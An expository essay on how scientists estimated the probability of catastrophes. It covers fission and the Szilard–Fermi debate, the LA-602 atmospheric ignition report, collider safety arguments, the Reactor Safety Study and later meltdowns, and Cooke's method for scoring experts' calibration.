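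In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, tried to isolate what they took to be radium from bombarded uranium. The standard method was to add barium, which behaves like radium and carries it out of solution, and then separate the two. But the radioactivity stayed with the barium. They concluded that the radioactive substance was itself barium, an element just over half as heavy as uranium, and called this "a drastic step" that contradicted all previous experience. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped from Germany to Sweden, worked out the physics with her nephew Otto Frisch. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can stretch like a drop of liquid until the positive charges at its two ends push it apart. Meitner and Frisch calculated that each split would release about 200 MeV. Frisch detected the energetic fragments on 13 January 1939 and named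 the process fission.

Other physicists accepted fission almost at once. In Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first argued that it was impossible, but changed his mind a few hours later when he saw the signals on an oscilloscope. Szilard sent a telegram on 26 January cancelling his letter to the Admiralty.

### Ten percent

Fission could sustain a chain reaction only if the splitting nuclei released neutrons. Szilard expected them to, because heavy nuclei have more neutrons for each proton than lighter ones do, so the fragments would have neutrons to spare. Fermi, by then at Columbia University, and his colleague John Dunning each thought of the possibility independently. Frisch did not think of it until a colleague suggested it, and he then reasoned that there could not be enough neutrons, because a chain reaction would already have destroyed uranium deposits. The deposits had in fact survived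 because less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that slow neutrons split, and because impurities in the ore absorb neutrons.

Szilard wanted the physicists to keep the idea from Germany, and asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi. According to Szilard, Fermi answered "Nuts!" When the two asked him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

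The dialogue comes from Szilard's memory some twenty years later, so the exact words and the figure are uncertain. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells the story for the debate about AI risk and adds that "Fermi reconsidered". Szilard's account does not include this, and he says their disagreement lasted. A letter he wrote in August 1939 is better evidence of how he saw the odds. In it, he explained that he could not have expected a university to pay for the first experiments because in January there had been only "a remote possibility" of a chain reaction in uranium, the phrase he later attributed to Fermi. Szilard may have thought a chain reaction somewhat more likely than Fermi did, but the letter does not suggest a large gap.

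They disagreed about what to do. Both wanted to be conservative, Szilard recalled. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. A probability cannot settle such a dispute without some estimate of costs. Suppose a precaution costs C, the danger is real with probability p, and the precaution then has a chance e of preventing a loss L. On average, the precaution is worth taking if

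p × e × L > C

At Fermi's figure of 10 percent, a precaution that is certain to work is worthwhile if the loss it would prevent is more than ten times as bad as the precaution's drawbacks. If the precaution has only a one-in-five chance of working, the loss must be more than fifty times as bad. Someone could therefore accept Fermi's figure and still favour secrecy, or accept a higher figure and oppose secrecy because too many laboratories would have to cooperate.

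An experiment was easier to justify, and Szilard and Fermi each did one. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor and rented a gram of radium. To make slow neutrons, he put the radium inside a block of beryllium, using an effect he had helped discover in 1934 while pursuing his mistaken guess. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected fast neutrons coming from uranium in one afternoon. Fermi's group found them with a different kind of experiment, and Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published the same discovery on 18 March. Early measurements gave 2 or 3.5 neutrons per fission. The correct figure is about 2.5, so just over 40 percent of the neutrons must cause another fission to sustain a chain reaction.

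The physicists still had to work out how to keep enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and they again corrected one another. Szilard and Fermi believed that a mixture of uranium and water would work until George Placzek, a visiting physicist, told them it would not. Szilard then turned to graphite, which Fermi's team used in the Chicago reactor of 1942. In April 1939, Bohr doubted that anyone could build a bomb, because separating enough uranium-235 would take "the entire efforts of a country". He was right that it would take an enormous effort, but the United States undertook that effort and spent about $2 billion on the bomb.

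Szilard's case for secrecy in February 1939 was stronger than the case for publishing, because even a modest chance of keeping an atomic bomb from Hitler was worth delaying a few physics papers. Fermi still favoured publication in March, but agreed to accept the majority's view when Szilard and Teller argued against it. Then they learned that the Paris team was publishing, and Fermi saw no further point in holding back. Szilard wanted to keep withholding their results, hoping that Joliot-Curie in Paris would change his mind, but the head of Columbia's physics department decided to publish. On 22 April the Paris team reported its count of 3.5 neutrons per fission. Within a week German officials and scientists had met and decided to secure all the uranium in Germany, which silence at Columbia alone could not have prevented.

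## Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss the design of an atomic bomb, and one of them, Edward Teller, asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere. They had to answer by calculation, because the only direct test was to explode a bomb, which would have killed everyone if the answer was yes. Szilard and Fermi, by contrast, had been able to check uranium for neutrons with a little radium.

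Teller worried that the bomb's heat could make nitrogen in the air fuse. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. They normally repel each other, but in very hot air some collide hard enough to fuse. If the energy released heated the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction going, fusion could spread around the world.

Hans Bethe, who was at the meeting, described what followed in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, went to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe did the calculations and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted his answer, so the group's agreement was based on Bethe's work alone.

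Compton remembered the outcome differently. He wrote in his memoirs that he and Oppenheimer thought they needed experiments to rule out the danger, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). But when the project exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

### Energy gained and energy lost

Teller had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after Trinity. A nuclear fire can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. They therefore calculated a safety factor for each temperature:

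safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

If this is above 1, the fire dies out.

Since they had no measurements of the fusion rate, they deliberately overestimated it. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy to overcome their repulsion, and that each fusion released 17.7 MeV, the most that any likely reaction could supply. To estimate the energy loss, they calculated how quickly the nuclei would pass energy to the surrounding electrons. Fast electrons emit X-rays when nuclei deflect them, which carry energy away because air is transparent to X-rays.

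At lower temperatures, the losses were thousands of times larger than the gains. This ratio, the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. A fusion rate 60 percent higher than they assumed would have eliminated that margin, but the rate they chose was almost certainly too high already, and no bomb could make the air that hot. Bethe (1946), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the temperature of the air around a bomb at roughly a million degrees, about 100,000 times lower.

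A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air. The fastest particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres through air, so they would escape a much smaller fireball without heating it. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material if all the energy went into the air. The three men expected at most 1 percent to do so, which raises the requirement to more than 100,000 tonnes. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram, which was too little by a factor of about a hundred million.

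Even so, the abstract of LA-602, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes only that no self-sustaining chain "is likely to be started". Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed for a remote chance that the air would burn in some more complicated way than the one they had analysed. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. They called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked measurements.

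That work came in the early 1950s, when the United States was developing hydrogen bombs up to a thousand times as powerful as the Trinity bomb. As Wiescher and Langanke recount, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly what the data was for. They found fusion less likely than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that no explosion could start a spreading nuclear fire in the Earth's air or oceans. They found that igniting an ocean would take a bomb of 20 million megatons even if the water contained twenty times its real amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily.

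Bethe had also offered evidence from the stars in 1946. Stars contain all the common elements of air and water, and he put the temperature at their centres at about 20 million degrees, far hotter than the air around a bomb. If those elements could react explosively at such temperatures, the stars would already have used them up. Even the reaction between carbon and hydrogen, one of the most important in stars, would take several million years to consume the sun's carbon. Bethe treated this evidence as supplementary because physicists knew the temperatures inside stars only from theory. But it could reveal a mistake that checking his arithmetic would miss, since any reaction he had forgotten to include would still occur in stars.

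### Three in a million

The best-known number from this episode comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, not from LA-602. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, her article said Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Buck added that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's.

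Compton reportedly set three in a million as the limit, although people often quote it as the calculated risk. Neither LA-602 nor Bethe's account contains a probability to compare with it. A safety factor is a ratio of two rates, and turning it into a probability would require judging how likely each assumption was to be wrong, and by how much. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Bethe had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition.

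Bethe was defending his own work, and he had once been more cautious in public. Soon after the war, Time reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the Trinity test in July than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts. Fermi had jokingly taken bets at the test on whether the air would catch fire. The size of the flash so surprised James Conant, one of the project's leaders, that he thought for a moment the air had caught fire. These accounts suggest some lingering doubt, but none supports a particular probability.

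Compton's limit of three in a million would need justification. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The success of the test cannot show that the risk was below Compton's limit, because the world would probably have survived even if the chance of ignition had been 10 percent.

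### The reaction that Castle Bravo's designers left out

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, according to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), but the actual yield was 15 megatons, two and a half times the middle of that range. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and killed one of the boat's crew.

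The bomb contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses easily, but they treated lithium-7 as inert. The explosion's fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 and made more tritium. According to Ord and colleagues, this neglected reaction contributed most of the bomb's energy. The designers understood the relevant physics and knew that lives depended on the result, but they left out an important process, as builders of reactor risk models have also done.

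LA-602 could have contained the same kind of mistake. If an overlooked reaction had released two and a half times as much energy as assumed, it would have wiped out the safety factor of 1.6 at 10 MeV. But it would have made almost no difference to the hundred-million-fold shortfall in the energy needed to reach that temperature. LA-602 also overestimated the danger on purpose, while Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict the actual yield. With such a large margin, LA-602's conclusion could withstand errors that would ruin a best guess like theirs.

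### The chance that the argument is wrong

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, raised a broader objection in March 1946, before the navy tested a bomb under water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what would happen under such new conditions. Ord and colleagues turn this kind of doubt into a formula. When experts calculate the chance of a disaster, they are really giving its chance if their argument is sound. The overall chance is:

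P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 100. The total is then:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

This is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a much smaller reported risk would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar point about a talk by the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

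The formula shows that a tiny reported risk may be too low, but it cannot supply the right figure, because two of its inputs are hard to estimate. The first is the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues put this at one in 1,000, based partly on a study of medical journals. It estimated that between one and ten of every 1,000 papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading ones do. Physics may have a different error rate, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The second input, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is even harder to estimate, because many errors leave the conclusion intact. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in 100, the total in the example would be about two in a billion.

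### Cosmic rays and colliders

Physicists also had to rule out a catastrophe from particle colliders in advance. Critics feared that collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of their own kind. The basic reply is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. The survival of those bodies is evidence that such collisions are not dangerous.

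This argument has a gap because a cosmic ray hits a target that is almost at rest, so whatever it creates may pass straight through the Earth. But a head-on collision between two beams in a collider can create something slow enough to stay. A 1999 safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven in New York, therefore covered collisions between cosmic rays in space, whose products could slow down and end up inside new stars. It used the rate at which stars explode to estimate that the risk from strangelets was below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the analysis. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

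In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in an important safety argument that experts had missed. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, so its survival is weak evidence of how often planets are destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. This upper limit was lower than the previous one.

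For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Steven Giddings and Mangano combined three arguments about black holes in 2008, which Ord and colleagues summarise:

- Several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If black holes did not evaporate, those made by cosmic rays could pass harmlessly through the Earth only if they quickly lost their electric charge. Current physics suggests that stable black holes could not do this.
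- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or grow so fast that cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Each argument guards against a flaw in the previous one. Suppose one argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it fails is one in 100. The possible flaw then adds a risk of one in 100,000. A second argument that is equally reliable and fails independently reduces the added risk to one in 100 million, if the chance of disaster when both fail is still one in 100. But if a shared assumption has a one in 10,000 chance of undermining both arguments, the added risk is about one in a million, even if they are otherwise sound. The observation of old stars is therefore valuable because it does not depend on black holes evaporating, though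 working out how fast black holes would grow still requires a theory of gravity.

Ord and colleagues did not think this settled the matter. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider and that only one in 10,000 such safety arguments was flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would still have to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no good argument for a figure that low. A defender of the collider could reply that a flaw in the safety argument would not by itself cause black holes to form, last and grow. Ord and colleagues also considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. They answered that nobody knows a way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding it.

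## Reactor accidents and the scoring of experts

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission set out to estimate the danger from commercial nuclear power plants. None of the large water-cooled reactors in these plants had melted down by then, but engineers had long records of pump, valve and pipe failures from reactors, coal-fired power stations and chemical works. They hoped to calculate the probability of a rare disaster from the probabilities of these ordinary faults. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the older agency as regulator before the study was finished, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Reactors have now run for long enough to compare the study's estimate with real accidents, a check that isn't possible for LA-602's analysis of atmospheric ignition.

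In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million for each year a reactor ran. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. The Reactor Safety Study replaced this overall judgement with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people on the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million.

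### Building a rare disaster out of ordinary faults

After a reactor shuts down, the nuclear reaction stops within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel reaches about 2,800 °C and melts. Rasmussen's team therefore looked for every way a reactor could lose its cooling.

They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. Here is one path, using the study's own rough figures for a reactor with a small broken pipe:

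1. The pipe breaks, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year.
2. The emergency cooling fails, which has a chance of 1 in 100. The core then melts, so a melt by this route has a chance of 1 in 100,000.
3. The containment building around the reactor fails in a particularly harmful way, which has a chance of 1 in 10. This brings the total to one in a million.

The worst consequences also require the wind to carry the radioactivity towards a large population. The team gave that combination a chance of about 1 in 1,000, reducing the overall probability to one in a billion. Each of the four factors is within the range of ordinary experience, even though the overall probability seems too small for anyone to know.

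The multiplication is valid only if each probability takes account of the earlier steps. If the plant has lost all electric power, for example, the emergency pumps will certainly fail, so multiplying by their usual failure rate would greatly understate the probability of the accident.

Whole safety systems had rarely failed, so the team estimated their chance of failure with the other kind of diagram, a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Emergency equipment needs alternating current to run its motors and direct current for the controls that switch them on. If each supply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one is about 2 in 1,000, because either failure is enough. But alternating current can come from the grid or from the plant's diesel generators, so it is lost only if both sources fail. If those failures are independent, the chance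 of losing both is the product of their probabilities.

The team followed each branch down to parts with known failure rates. A typical tree had about 300 basic causes, and some 30,000 combinations of them could make the system fail. People caused many of the failures. The team estimated a 1 in 100 chance that an operator would forget to open a valve, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the valve would stick shut by itself. A pump that is out of service for maintenance one hour a week is unavailable 0.6 percent of the time, which can matter more than all its mechanical faults.

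Most of the failure rates were uncertain, and the top of the range for each was 10 or 100 times the bottom. The team had a computer draw values at random from these ranges and recalculate the result many times to see how much it varied. They concluded that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, and "almost certainly" no more often than once in about 3,300 reactor-years. With 100 reactors running, the chance of a melt somewhere in the United States would be 1 in 200 each year.

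This estimate was 50 times the one in a million that people in the field had often quoted for a core melt. Most of the estimated probability came from small leaks and from routine disturbances that force a reactor to shut down, such as a loss of outside power. Breaks in the largest pipes contributed only about a tenth as much. By estimating many small steps, the specialists had arrived at a higher probability than their profession did when it judged the whole plant at once.

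As a check, the team noted that civilian and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without harming the public, and took this to suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000 reactor-years. The check was weak, because reactors averaging one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years would still have had a 14 percent chance of running that long without one.

### The Lewis review

The study's executive summary was much more reassuring than the calculations behind it. According to the summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was, but this comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the team also predicted about 170 cancer deaths a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total.

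After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study's summary, the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, with the physicist Harold Lewis as chairman. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's estimate of the melt rate was too high or too low. They were certain that the team had understated the uncertainty, but could not say by how much.

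Some of the errors the reviewers found made reactors look too dangerous. The study gave operators almost no credit for improvising, as they had in 1975, when a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled much of its emergency equipment. Others made reactors look too safe. The team had handled failures with a shared cause badly, some of its statistical methods were wrong, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. They also found the report so hard to follow that other experts could not review it properly, which removed much of the advantage a calculation usually has over an unsupported opinion.

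The reviewers still thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. But one of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to show, with high confidence, that the risk of a meltdown was far below the limit that experience had already set.

In January 1979 the NRC (1979) accepted the findings and withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. It no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable, but it allowed its staff to use the trees to compare designs or rank dangers. This distinction was sensible because an error in a failure rate used for two designs may largely cancel when they are compared, but it will remain in an estimate of either design's absolute risk.

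Some defenders of the study thought the reviewers had been too cautious. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's rate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. The firm had analysed data for the original study, so it was partly defending its own work. Yet it agreed that the stated uncertainty was too small, by a factor of 13. Lewis told the American television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, in *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed too.

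### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators and shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened as designed but failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

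The accident at Three Mile Island combined a routine disturbance, a small leak and human error. Rasmussen's team had found all three important, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting them in its research and rules. Rasmussen's study had therefore been right about which dangers mattered most, and the NRC had been slow to act on it. The accident also fitted the study's prediction that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. The containment building held, very little radioactivity escaped, and nobody died at the time.

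The accident was harder to reconcile with the estimated rate. American commercial reactors of this type had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was about 2 percent, and even at the study's upper limit it was about 11 percent. The accident could have been bad luck, but it was still evidence for a higher rate. Exactly one melt in 400 reactor-years is about eight times as probable at a true rate of 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 20,000. Someone who had thought the lower rate four times as likely as the higher one should now have thought the higher rate twice as likely as the lower one.

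### Counting melted cores

Since then, one reactor core melted at Chernobyl in Ukraine in 1986, and three melted at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If the study's rate applied to all of them, one core melt would be expected in that time, but five cores have melted in the three accidents.

Comparing those two numbers directly is unfair because the study covered American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to sustain the chain reaction. Chernobyl used graphite to sustain the reaction, and its design could become unstable at low power. The three Fukushima reactors were light-water reactors, but the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The table makes the comparison in four ways, each counting events differently, with approximate reactor-years. The last column shows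 the chance of at least the counted number of events if they occurred independently at the study's rate.

| What is counted | Events | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, all reactor types | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, all reactor types | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 | 8% |
| Accidents, light-water reactors | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 | 0.75 | 17% |
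| Accidents, American reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |

The observed rates are about three to five times the Rasmussen study's best estimate, but all are within its upper limit. The record clearly contradicts the estimate only if Fukushima is counted as three separate events, which it was not. The American record fits the study's scope best but contains only one accident, so it is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year. The older figure of one in a million fits the record much less well, since it would give even the single American accident only a 0.5 percent chance. The suggestion that Rasmussen's rate was 12 times too high has also held up poorly, since it would give the two light-water accidents a chance of about 0.2 percent.

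One could also count the accidents that melted some fuel at Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, in 1966 and at gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Adding these three to the five melted cores raises the rate to 1 in 2,500. But plants have changed since 1979, when operators and regulators began to apply the lessons of Three Mile Island. American reactors had one melt in their first 400 reactor-years and none in the roughly 4,600 since. An average over the whole period probably overstates the danger from a plant running today, though it is hard to say by how much.

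Fukushima showed that multiplying failure probabilities can understate risk when the failures share a cause. In the fault tree for electric power, a plant loses alternating current only if the grid and the diesel generators both fail. Suppose the grid has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, and the generators then have a 1 in 100 chance of failing too. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing both. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami it caused flooded the generators. If a disaster like that strikes a plant once in 1,000 years, the total chance of losing both is 11 times the multiplied figure. The shared cause accounts for most of that total, as the chance of a flawed argument did in the formula of Ord and colleagues.

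Rasmussen's team looked hard for shared causes of failure. They assigned common parts to several fault trees at once and tested how much the results changed if similar components all failed together. But they concluded that earthquakes and tidal waves were unlikely to affect the overall risk, because safety rules required plants to withstand them. Their study covered only American sites, but it relied on the same kind of reasoning that failed at Fukushima, where the designers had planned for a tsunami but not for one as large as the one that struck.

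*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the industry, objects that such calculations assume plants obey the safety rules and have no design faults, although inspectors find hundreds of faults and more than a thousand violations a year. The criticism is only partly fair to Rasmussen's study, because his team checked the design of selected components and raised the failure rates of those that fell short. But a tree can include only the faults its builders know about. When the NRC later analysed five plants, it found kinds of failure that specialists had understood less well in 1975, including leaking pump seals and unexpected dependencies between systems. It also found new ways for operators to save a reactor. The NRC advised caution about any calculated rate of core damage below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

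Despite these problems, the method spread, and the NRC says it now plays a major part in American nuclear regulation. The method's 1975 estimate was several times too low on most counts, but much closer than the number specialists had been quoting.

### Giving experts a test first

Rasmussen's team had too little data for some parts of the trees, especially human error, and had to rely on judgement. Anyone who uses expert judgement needs to know whose numbers to trust and how wide the ranges should be. Roger Cooke, the mathematician at Delft whose panels showed that experts' errors were correlated, developed a method he called the classical model, which tests experts before using their answers.

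The analyst asks each expert two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the analyst needs answered, such as how often a new kind of valve will leak. The test questions come from the same field and have answers that the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For example, an expert might estimate how many hours a particular plant's diesel generators were out of service last year.

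For each question, the expert gives three values. The true answer should have a 5 percent chance of being below the lowest value, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle one, and a 95 percent chance of being below the highest. The three values divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers. A true answer below the lowest value or above the highest is a miss. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one miss.

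The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. If n is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in a band and p is the share that should have, the analyst first calculates:

D = 2n × the sum over the four bands of s × ln(s/p)

An empty band adds nothing to D, which is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The analyst then uses a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom to find the probability of a value at least that large, and this probability is the expert's score. A score near 1 means the expert's misses are no worse than luck would explain, and a score near 0 means luck is a poor explanation.

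Suppose Dina and Erik each answer ten test questions. The true answers fall in Dina's four bands 1, 4, 5 and 0 times, so she has one miss, a D of 1.5 and a calibration score of 0.68. Erik's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so he has six misses, a D of 15 and a calibration score of 0.0018.

Calibration alone would reward someone who gave enormous ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the ranges are. The analyst sets a plausible range for each question, slightly wider than the experts' answers, and calculates the share r of that range covered by each band:

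information = the sum over the four bands of p × ln(p/r)

The information score is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole plausible range, and it grows as the expert concentrates it in a smaller part. For the generator question, suppose the plausible range is 0 to 100 hours. Dina answers 20, 50 and 80, which scores 0.23. Erik answers 45, 50 and 55, which scores 1.76. Assume that each expert's average over all ten questions equals their score on this one.

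An expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score. Anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, such as 0.05, gets no weight. The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' probability distributions for the target questions.

| | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
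| Erik | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.76 | 0.003 |
| Erik with two fewer misses | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 0.18 |

Dina gets all the weight with a cut-off and would get 98 percent without one. Erik's ranges are almost eight times as informative as hers, but calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, so precision cannot make up for bad calibration. Precision matters much more among experts who pass the cut-off. If Erik had missed four answers instead of six, he would have received slightly more weight than Dina, although she missed only one.

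A simpler alternative to performance weights is to give every expert equal weight, which requires no test. This also corrects some overconfidence, because averaging distributions from people who disagree produces a wider one. If the analyst gave Dina and Erik equal weight on the generator question, the combined distribution would put a 48 percent chance on the answer lying outside Erik's range of 45 to 55 hours, compared with the 10 percent Erik gave. Performance weights therefore have to do better than equal weights to justify the test.

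### What the test can and cannot measure

A test of ten questions can reliably identify someone as overconfident as Erik, but it can easily misrank experts whose skills are closer. An expert whose "90 percent" ranges contain the answer only 70 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of missing three answers or fewer. Three misses, with two answers on one side of the ranges and one on the other, still earn a calibration score of 0.31. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 26 percent chance of missing at least two.

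This also makes it hard to tell whether the weights improve the combined forecast. If an analyst chooses and tests the weights on the same ten questions, the result is biased in favour of the weights, because they already reflect which experts happened to do well on those questions. The bias is even larger if the analyst also picks the cut-off that gives the best result. It is fairer to set the weights on some questions and score the combination on the rest, but this leaves even fewer questions for choosing the weights. With five, the expert whose ranges are right 70 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of missing at most one, in which case the analyst would see nothing wrong. Holding questions back can therefore make the method look worse than it would be with the full set.

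*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes an exchange between Cooke and two psychologists, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who object to his test questions. They argue that the test mostly measures skill at expressing uncertainty. Someone who knows little about valves but is good at setting ranges could outscore a valve specialist who is usually closer to the truth but too confident. Bolger and Rowe see no reason why that advantage should carry over to the target questions. Cooke replies that he weights experts by calibration on purpose, and he sees no reason to doubt that good calibration carries over. The two sides were still arguing 25 years after he introduced the method.

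Each side has a reasonable case, depending on what the experts are estimating. Cooke's assumption is plausible when test questions can closely resemble the target, such as next year's failure rate for a familiar kind of pump. Nobody can write such questions for the chance that an untried reactor will melt, because no similar answers are known. An engineer's calibration on pumps may then be a poor guide to their calibration on the whole plant, as Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise would suggest. Reactor engineers also lack the quick feedback on core melts that racegoers get on races. This weakens the defence of expert probabilities by Lewis and colleagues, who had pointed out that racetrack odds match the results remarkably well over the long run.

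There is also less evidence than one might expect that experts judge risk better than other people. Rae and Alexander discuss an influential early study comparing experts with laypeople, whose "experts" included a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist. Rowe and George Wright later reviewed eight more such comparisons and found that none had shown whose estimates were accurate, only that the groups' answers differed.

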